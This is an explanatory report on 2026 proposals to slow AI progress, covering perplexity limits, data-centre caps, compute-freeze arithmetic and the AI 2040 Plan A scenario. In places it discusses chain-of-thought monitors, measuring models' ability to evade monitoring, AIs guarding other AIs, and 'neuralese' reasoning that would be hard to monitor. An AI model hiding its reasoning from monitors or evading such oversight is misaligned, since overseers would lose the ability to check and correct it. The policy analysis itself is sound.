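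OpenAI runs the test on some of its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5's loss on this code was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This means the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 47%, which looks like a small change for such a large difference in what the models can do.

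Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" when the loss falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central part of Pachocki's proposal. Developers would commit not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. An example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. A company that reached the limit before the milestone would have to pause until the monitoring research reached it.

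Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair as long as the proposal contains no number. Still, OpenAI's position has put it at some disadvantage. It published figures that show competitors how far along it is, and it says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost".

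More basically, a limit on perplexity may not limit capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and explaining why loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss does not capture what reinforcement learning adds after pretraining. Companies can also alter the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. And if they could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

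Some of his figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists, compare the loss of OpenAI models with their score on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is far more capable because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o1 and o3 but scores below both. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

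Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If governments had frozen perplexity at GPT-4's level in 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 could have gone ahead. Part of the lack of change may come from a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens during that time. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit introduced now would probably have more effect than one introduced in 2023.

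One estimate of the effect comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. It found that when the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model stayed the same, models whose weights anyone can download improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity alone would slow progress rather than halt it, cutting its speed roughly in half at most. In the example, capability would double about every eight months and reach 26 after three years instead of 512. Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over, especially if a cap left companies with no other way to improve and they concentrated on reinforcement learning.

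Comparing companies is harder still. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two equally good models both have a loss of 1.2 per word. If one uses 1.2 tokens per word and the other uses 1.5, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. The second would reach the same per-token limit first without being any better. Measuring loss per character of a shared text would fix this, but the companies would need a text that none of them had trained on. Each company currently uses its own code, so Kaplan says outsiders can compare how steeply the loss curves fall but not the loss values.

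Kaplan would rather combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offers to share data with OpenAI and others. The speedup of AI research is closest to what both companies fear, but it is the hardest to measure objectively, as METR's uncertain estimate for Anthropic showed.

Anthropic's curve also shows progress that customers cannot see. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), it includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic had recently paused general releases of new frontier models.

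### A cap on new data centres

In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, Wenger proposes limiting data centre construction rather than restricting AI models. The United States and China would agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centres each may build. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. He calls the cap coarse but expects it to cause a significant delay, because he thinks recursive self-improvement depends on adding enormous amounts of capacity.

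The main attraction of this limit is that inspectors could check it without anyone having to decide how dangerous a model is or trust a company's own test. Wenger takes the method from nuclear non-proliferation, in which states declare their sites, an agency accounts for their nuclear material, and inspectors visit. Data centres of a gigawatt or more are visible from space and give off a lot of heat, so he thinks they are easier to find than enrichment plants. An agency could account for processors and memory chips instead of uranium, since only a few suppliers make the advanced ones.

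However, electricity is an indirect measure of capability. Chips keep getting more efficient, and if they did 40% more calculations per watt each year, the same amount of power would provide 2.7 times as much compute after three years. Wenger's chip accounting could limit this growth only if the agreement also restricted replacing old chips. Companies could also improve their algorithms or move compute from serving customers to research.

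How much new capacity frontier models need is also uncertain. 凤凰网 quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often far less, and that people tend to overestimate the figure. His claim doesn't refute Wenger, because experiments take a lot of compute on top of the final training run. But it suggests that existing data centres could support many more generations of models, so the cap would slow progress rather than stop it.

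Wenger thinks the companies themselves would benefit from an enforced agreement to slow down. He argues that businesses are years away from making full use of current models, so each extra dollar spent on racing earns less, but no company can stop alone without losing its position. An agreement would let the companies' revenue catch up. He expects share prices to fall, but prefers a managed fall now to a larger one after more borrowing. His argument holds only if the companies see the race as he does. A company that expects to win the whole market by building self-improving AI first has a reason to refuse, even if the average company would gain.

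He hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate the cap during Xi's visit to the United States in September. Amodei applauds a much more modest outcome of that visit, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. By the end of the month Trump was backing more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

### The White House Accord

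Trump did so on the day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

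Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the reported terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the terms sets a growth rate, a ceiling or a waiting period, so a company could meet all of them while developing AI as fast as it can.

The Accord could still affect the pace of development later. The companies agreed to establish safety standards, and Mowshowitz quotes Altman saying that talks about perplexity could be part of that work. The White House is also considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Even then, audits would slow development only if companies had to wait for the results, or if somebody had the power to block a model that failed, which Amodei's proposed law includes.

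Nvidia is one of the companies that signed, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says AI development should go faster. Nvidia sells the chips that fill data centres and would lose business under a cap like Wenger's. But the best argument for speed does not depend on Nvidia's interests, and Amodei makes part of it himself. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

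## How far limits on computing power would slow progress

Wenger would cap data centres, and Lifland would cap the compute that companies use for research. Both caps would limit only physical compute, which forecasters multiply by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it to get "effective compute".

### What a freeze would leave

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it is easiest to measure growth in doublings, which can be added. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 2.3 doublings. A common estimate for algorithmic efficiency is threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings. Together they make effective compute grow 15-fold a year, or 3.9 doublings. If governments froze physical compute and researchers kept finding better methods at the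 old rate, 1.6 of the 3.9 doublings would remain, and progress would run at 41% of its old pace.

Even a complete freeze on hardware growth would slow progress by a factor of about two and a half rather than halt it. The slowdown would be more severe if researchers need ever more compute to find better methods or to benefit from them. If efficiency growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, progress would continue at only 15% of its old pace.

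On Epoch's index of general capability, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) came out. Models without that ability had gained 6 points a year. The index rises by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of effective compute, so 41% of today's pace would be a little under 6 points a year, about the rate before reasoning models. At 15%, it would be about 2 points a year, equal to the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. In the earlier example, where capability doubles every four months, the doubling time would become 10 months at 41% of today's pace and 27 months at 15%.

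The estimate of how fast training compute is growing is fairly reliable. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold a year, and across that range a freeze would leave between 38% and 44% of the pace of progress, so the 41% estimate changes little. But training compute may not keep growing this fast even without a cap, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips for ever. If training compute were going to grow 2.5-fold a year anyway, a freeze would leave 55% of the pace.

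Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites figures from threefold to 60-fold. At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and acknowledges that the number is somewhat arbitrary. The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk.

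| Estimate of efficiency growth | Per year | Pace left if compute stops growing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 32% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 44% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 59% |
| MIRI, catching up | 60-fold | 72% |

The estimates vary partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure is for how quickly developers need less compute to match an existing level of ability. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Nobody can distill a model that doesn't exist yet, so catch-up figures overstate how much progress would continue at the frontier during a freeze.

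*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports the same split. Over the period it covers, the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000, while frontier advances came mainly from a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute. The low estimates are therefore a better guide to how fast the best model improves, while the high ones matter more for how soon everybody else gets the same abilities.

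### When AI does the research

These estimates mostly describe years in which people did nearly all the research. If AI tripled the speed of algorithmic research and nothing else held it back, three years of efficiency gains would arrive in one, so efficiency would grow 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3) a year instead of threefold. That is 4.8 doublings a year, more than the old total of 3.9, so progress would be faster than before even with hardware frozen.

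| Case | Compute per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Compared with the old pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old trend | 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 100% |
| Compute frozen | None | 3-fold | 3-fold | 41% |
| Compute frozen, methods suffer | None | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 15% |
| Research three times as fast | 5-fold | 27-fold | 135-fold | 181% |
| Research three times as fast, compute frozen | None | 27-fold | 27-fold | 122% |

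A tripling is plausible, since METR thinks Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed within a year, partly because of AI. But 27-fold is an upper bound, because other constraints nearly always slow research.

One obstacle is that good ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard economic model of innovation, in which a one-off increase in research effort speeds up progress for a while before the pace gradually returns to its earlier level. The paper estimates that 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. On that estimate, tripling the effort once would eventually make algorithms three times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, a gain equal to one ordinary year's progress. To sustain 27-fold growth, AI would have to keep getting better at research as fast as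 the research got harder.

Extra researchers also get in each other's way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this as duplication, so that doubling the research effort less than doubles the pace. In a July report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers might make limited progress if they could not divide the work and combine the results.

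AI is also likely to speed up some parts of the job much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that tells chips how to do their arithmetic. If it already runs at 50% of the theoretical maximum, research can at most double its speed. They expect growth spurts in which AI quickly exhausts the improvements it is good at finding, after which further gains depend on progress in the other parts.

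The main obstacle to progress under a compute limit is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly feed into a product. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves this obstacle out, so its results are not enough to determine how well a compute limit would work.

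### Whether better methods need more chips

Gundlach and colleagues have the most direct evidence that limits on computing power slow progress. They took a small modern language model, swapped out its components one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. This included the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which today's chatbots run. Earlier work by Ho and others had estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, so the experiments left most of that gain unexplained.

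Researchers found much of the missing gain by training both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 7.9 times for an easy accuracy target to 29 times for a harder one. When they extended this trend to the compute budgets of 2023, the switch to transformers accounted for a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it reads added a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. All the other changes together added a factor of 2.6. The reconstructed total gain is 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

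If this is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was companies using more and more compute on a couple of old ones. A freeze would immediately stop the gains from adding compute. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that progress is about 1.6-fold a year when model size and the amount of data are held fixed. With hardware frozen, that would leave 17% of the 15-fold pace, close to the pessimistic case above.

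However, the experiments used very small models, the largest with 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and the trend lines extend about 100,000-fold beyond the largest LSTM runs. The team reports that the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain if the measured difference between the designs were off by a quarter. It ran no experiments on training data, and its reconstruction stops in 2023, before companies began using reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models.

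Those omissions matter because Ho thinks better data explains a large part of recent progress, and gains from better data may depend less on scale. He wrote in February that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. That fits Sam McCandlish's figure of under 10^26 FLOP for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which is less than a fifth of Epoch's estimate for xAI's older Grok 4.

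Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past data may exaggerate how much a freeze on computing power would slow progress. Companies may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have ever more chips. If the supply stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit the chips they had. Nobody has ever frozen compute at the frontier, so there is no direct test. However, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found, through a literature review and small experiments, that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If that holds in future, companies could look for methods that suit the chips they had and still not find the largest advances.

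#### Can thinking replace experiments?

Even if a method works on any number of chips, researchers may need many chips to discover it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied whether extra brainpower can make up for scarce compute. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. They looked at how strongly the companies shifted from people towards chips as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay.

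The elasticity of substitution measures how easily research effort can replace computing power. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for missing compute, for example by choosing better experiments. If it is below 1, adding researchers helps less and less, and eventually the shortage of compute limits the pace of progress. In that case, a runaway loop of software improvements on fixed hardware would require each improvement to make the next so much easier that even a fixed human staff would set it off. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

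Counting research compute as a simple total gave an estimate of 2.58. Counting it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. The two estimates use the same 27 data points but support opposite conclusions.

Counting experiments at frontier size seems closer to how the work is done, since many ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones. But the estimate based on this count is also more fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. This makes the number of frontier-size experiments the same for every company and year, even though that number is what they are trying to study. They warn that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time. One-third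 also seems far too low, since Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024.

#### If compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that compute is the bottleneck and work out what follows. Let A be the efficiency of algorithms and E the compute spent on experiments. Their equation for progress is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

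where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ how much extra experiments help. As long as E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Both parts of effective compute then grow in proportion to hardware. They measure capability by the length of task a model can complete, which rises as a fixed power of effective compute. So if compute grows half as fast, task length also grows half as fast.

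They applied this to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. Models that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and models that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the simple trend. When they let human researchers contribute too, halving compute growth cut the growth in task length by 45% instead of 50%. The same formula implies that stopping compute growth altogether would eventually cut the growth in task length by about 90%.

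The effect of a freeze would build up over time. In the simplest case, with β equal to 1 and experiments held constant, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year instead of by the same percentage. Starting from a threefold annual rate, it would grow 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. Over the three years, efficiency would grow 4.3-fold instead of 27-fold, and overall progress would average 18% of its old pace. The decline would be gentler if ideas got harder to find more slowly.

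The supporting data link compute to capability but don't test the assumption that experiments set the pace of discovery. Within each of two model families whose members differ mainly in size, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, task length rose with training compute at nearly the same rate on every benchmark. Newer evidence is a poor fit for strict proportionality between compute growth and progress. Epoch's capability index began to rise more than twice as fast when reasoning models arrived, with no matching jump in Epoch's estimate of compute growth. However, companies have published little about training compute since 2024, so compute growth could have jumped without appearing in the data.

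#### Can AI make up the difference?

If AI keeps getting better at research, it could supply the growth that the chips no longer do. Cunningham and colleagues set out when this would be enough. They multiply three numbers:

- the return to research, which they put at 1
- the extra research effort that each additional point on Epoch's index brings
- the points gained for each unit of growth in efficiency (measured as a natural logarithm), about 6.5

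If the product is greater than 1, progress speeds up even with a fixed number of chips and people. The unknown middle number therefore has to be 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, to break even. A new model that scored one point higher than the last, as Claude Opus 4.8 did, would have to raise total research effort by about 15% to break even.

The estimate of the actual figure starts from the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, that gain comes to about 9% a point, though the fourfold figure is probably too high. By this calculation, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, so progress would gradually slow if hardware were frozen.

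That conclusion could easily be reversed. Their return of 1 is based on efficiency growing threefold a year. If it grows tenfold, as Ho guesses, and their other inputs stay the same, the return doubles and the break-even value drops to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and recent models probably add more per point than earlier ones. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that its researchers' use of such agents was still doubling about every month. This heavier use is a reason not to treat 9% as current, though it doesn't prove that research is going faster.

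Ho leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would prevent a runaway loop, but he sees about a 15% chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. At the old pace, that much progress in effective compute would take over four years.

On present evidence, a freeze on all compute growth would probably slow progress at first to between a sixth and a little over half of its old pace. Progress would then slow further each year, unless automated research improved fast enough to offset the loss. AI companies could narrow this range by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment, as well as the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the chips or twice the staff.

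Even if AI could keep improving itself without more hardware, the effects might still be slow to reach most people. Cunningham and colleagues expect this self-improvement to favour work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and software, over the messier tasks that make up most jobs.

### What different limits leave open

How much a limit slows progress also depends on which part of the process it covers. The table compares several limits, both with research at its historical speed and with AI having tripled that speed. The figures for limits on chips are probably too high, because they leave out any slowdown those limits would cause in the improvement of methods.

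| Limit | What stays open | Pace left, historical research speed | Pace left, research three times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No growth in total compute | Better methods, moving chips from customers to research | 41% | 67% |
| No growth in the largest training run | Better methods, more experiments, many smaller runs | 41% | 67% |
| Fixed share for research | Growth in total compute, better methods | 100% after a one-off delay | 100% after a one-off delay |
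| No automated research | More chips, human research | About 100% | 55% |
| No growth in total compute and no automated research | Human research on existing chips | 41% | 22% |

#### Total compute

A cap on total compute also stops companies from using the revenue from better models to buy more chips. But it might take years to affect the largest training runs. If OpenAI still uses only a tenth of its research compute for final runs, it could make its largest run ten times bigger by giving up experiments. The largest runs usually grow fivefold a year, so this would equal about 17 months of growth, although without experiments the company would find fewer improvements to use in the run.

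If governments banned only new data centres, construction times would also delay the effect, because a data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build and projects already under way would keep adding chips. Meta's Hyperion site, due to reach its planned size by January 2028, would have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest site. A cap on spending would slow progress less than a cap on computing power, because each dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance every year. Progress would continue at 55% of its old pace under a spending cap, compared with 41% under a cap on computing power.

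Customers would compete with researchers for the same chips, but their service could still improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of a given quality about threefold a year. If that continued, the same number of chips could do about three times as much work for customers each year as the year before, at today's quality.

#### The largest training run

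A cap on the largest training run is easier to define and would affect only the few companies that train at that size. But it would leave most research compute alone, so companies could run more experiments, improve their data and do more reinforcement learning on models they had already trained. Whoever set the cap would also have to keep lowering it as methods improved.

A limit on computing power could still slow progress more than the arithmetic suggests if Gundlach and colleagues are right. Companies would lose the extra gains that existing methods give at larger scales, and they would find it harder to recognise a method whose benefit shows only in a very large training run.

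#### The 80/20 split

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States could begin with a domestic rule that reserves 80% of each company's compute for serving customers and leaves 20% for research and development. He thinks this is more feasible than people in Washington expect, and says some researchers at the AI companies are interested.

Reserving 80% of computing power for customers and 20% for research would have a large but temporary effect. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share for capability research falls from 64% to 19%, which cuts its compute by a factor of 3.4. The world's AI computing capacity is growing between 2.5- and 3.3-fold a year. If the company's capacity grew at that rate, its researchers would have as much compute as before within 12 to 16 months, and their compute would keep growing at the old rate. The split would therefore mainly cause a one-off delay of a little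 over a year. The company might even grow faster afterwards if the extra computing power for customers brought in more money for chips. To make the slowdown last, governments would have to lower the research share every year or cap total compute as well.

Inspectors would also find it difficult to tell whether computing power was serving customers or being used for research. Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop kits that would let a data centre run finished models but prevent it from training large new ones. Such kits could stop a hidden training run but not automated research agents, because those agents are finished models. Inspectors would have to know who was using the agents and what for, and a customer could be another AI company.

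#### Automated research

A limit on automated research would not reduce the number of chips or human researchers, so it would have little effect unless AI is about to speed up its own development. If AI is about to make research three times as fast, the limit would reduce progress to 55% of its default pace, a bigger reduction than freezing compute would achieve.

A ban on automated research is hard to define because companies now use AI in nearly all their research. A cap on compute would make the ban easier to enforce, since AI agents need chips to run on. The cap would also slow progress if the ban failed. In the example, freezing compute cuts the growth of effective compute from 135-fold to 27-fold a year, even if automated research continues.

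### When a compute limit would amount to a near-halt

Stopping the growth of compute would rarely bring progress close to a halt, at least in the first few years, but taking chips away from research could. If governments removed nine-tenths of research compute and froze the size of the largest training run, and the rate of discovery fell in proportion, efficiency would improve by about 11% in the first year, which is 4% of the old pace. Capability that used to double every four months would take about eight years to double.

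For that to happen, several conditions would have to hold together:

- The limit covers all research compute, including chips that companies could borrow from their customers, and inspectors count computing power rather than dollars or electricity.
- Better thinking cannot replace experiments, so the elasticity of substitution is well below 1.
- AI does not improve at research fast enough to make up for the missing compute.
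- Companies have few untested ideas or unreleased models that could keep progress going.
- Nobody can do the important work on chips outside the limit.

The condition about AI's own research ability is the most likely to fail over time, because each better model is more likely to be able to make progress without the experiments that the limit prevents. A government that wanted a near-halt would therefore have to impose the limit before research was largely automated, or ban automated research as well. The condition about chips outside the limit also becomes less likely to hold if methods keep improving. *The Closing Window* describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and compute limits no longer work at all.

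## AI 2040: Plan A, a negotiated slowdown described year by year

To slow AI for a decade, governments would have to limit chips, automated research and hidden projects all at once, and keep doing so through several elections. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, is the most detailed account of how they might do this. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo.

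Plan A is a scenario forecast, a detailed, dated story of one possible future, with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification and economics. The group recommends the plan but does not predict that anyone will follow it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a named author, explains that American leaders in the story make only good choices, while everybody else behaves realistically and cheats when it benefits them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that readers should take everything outside the main recommendations as a guess at what would happen if governments adopted them. The group is therefore recommending that America make its offer to China and forecasting that China would accept.

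### From the 2028 election to 2040

In the story, AI in 2027 and 2028 is more capable than in 2026 but not very different, and people still have to manage AI agents. AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 US presidential election. The winner could let the companies race, slow them by the few months the United States can spare without losing its lead, combine that slowdown with sabotage of Chinese projects, or shut development down (Plan S). Instead, the president makes a deal with China in 2029, when the leading companies are about a year from superintelligence.

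| Period | What happens to the best model | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 to 2028 | It improves as fast as companies can manage | Default path |
| About six months of 2029 | Training stops while both countries set up verification | Pause |
| About 2030 to the mid-2030s | It improves up to a ceiling that both governments raise together | Slowdown |
| Mid-2030s to about 2040 | It stays at the level of the best human experts | Pause |
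| 2040 | Improvement resumes and leads to superintelligence | End of the slowdown |

During the 2029 pause, most people would keep their chatbots, because engineers would fit existing data centres with the kits described earlier, which block only large training runs. The same companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, would later resume training in data centres that both governments could inspect. The governments would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and people in every country could use the resulting models.

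Under Plan A, companies reach top-expert-level AI in the mid-2030s instead of 2030. Progress that would have taken one year by default takes roughly six. The slowdown looks severe because it is compared with a default in which AI rapidly improves itself.

Governments then hold AI at that level for several years, although Kokotajlo also describes this pause as starting in the late 2030s. Safety depends on keeping the AIs in guarded data centres, with other AIs watching them, while very large numbers of copies research how to make their successors trustworthy. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that the pause could last, arguing that millions of AIs as good as the best human researchers would produce superintelligence within a few years. That would be hard to avoid if the copies were free to do AI research, but Plan A does not allow that, so the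 objection depends on whether inspectors could tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable.

Around 2040, when researchers are confident that the AIs are safe, governments give them the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons, while people continue to make policy. Superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander says it comes so quickly only to keep the story moving. He thinks that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

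The length of the slowdown is a compromise. Kokotajlo says the group's modelling gave an ideal length not far from ten years, and ten is a round number. A longer delay would leave more time for the agreement to break down, as arms-control treaties have done, and for a hidden project to catch up. Better chips and methods would also have more time to bring dangerous AI within reach of a university laboratory. Alexander adds that the world would be exposed for longer to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Kokotajlo would extend the pause if safety research was going badly, and shorten it if the research had gone well and the next US administration seemed likely to abandon the deal.

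### What the four principles do to the pace

Kokotajlo lists four principles, roughly in order of importance: buy time, make research transparent, spread AI broadly and keep progress reversible.

#### Buying time

This is the only principle that directly slows the best model. Governments forbid companies from letting AI automate AI research as fast as possible, and most of the improvement they allow comes from more chips. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson quotes the group's figures, in which the world's stock of AI compute grows fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and then 1.3-fold to twofold a year until 2040.

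The previous section's arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the resulting pace. Effective compute has been doubling about 3.9 times a year. If methods stopped improving and training runs grew fivefold a year, in line with the stock of chips, it would double about 2.3 times a year, or about 60% of the old pace. Progress in the early 2030s would therefore feel moderately slower than in the early 2020s, which fits Kokotajlo's description of progress at a historic pace. However, AI computing capacity now grows only about threefold a year, so this slowdown requires building data centres faster than today. People who want less construction would not get it from Plan A.

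#### Transparent research

Companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models, including code and experiments. They would keep customers' conversations and the finished models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) secret. Kokotajlo pushed for this openness against co-authors who thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough.

Publishing research helps every project that is behind catch up. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, estimates very roughly that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to hidden projects under full transparency. If researchers and auditors worked inside a secure perimeter and published only approved reports, about 47% would leak. If they could neither leave nor send messages out, about 14% would leak. The group still prefers full transparency because it worries more about regulators making bad decisions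 than about hidden projects. If research is secret, the only experts who understand the newest systems work for the companies that build them.

Making research visible to everyone could have the opposite effect on the leading companies. The group gives the example of "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of numbers instead of words that people can read. This might be more efficient, but it would make models much harder to monitor. Today each company has a reason to develop it before a competitor does. If everyone could see the work immediately, a company that developed it would give up safety without gaining an advantage over its competitors.

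Critics of the plan reply that open research has usually made AI advance faster. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. A company can also profit from being first even if others may copy it. In the worst case, a published method would be efficient enough to produce dangerous AI on modest hardware, and limits on large data centres would no longer help.

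Plan A would prevent most new secrets from being developed by having regulators control what companies may try on large clusters, so there would be less to leak. This works best if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past gains in efficiency depended on very large training runs, since someone with a few thousand chips would benefit little from reading about them. I doubt the incentive alone would slow research much, so most of the slowdown would have to come from the direct limits.

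#### Spreading AI broadly

Letting companies in many countries catch up narrows the gap between the best model and what everyone else has, without slowing the best model. Kokotajlo wants this mainly to keep one company or president from controlling all the most capable AIs. He also complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much better for the world if they automated those last.

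#### Keeping progress reversible

Reversibility is meant to keep the new data centres from being used if the deal breaks down, and it has no effect on the pace of AI progress while the deal lasts. Each side would be able to destroy the data centres the other had built, and the chips in them would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China in one such as Canada, so that an attack on them would be less likely to start a world war.

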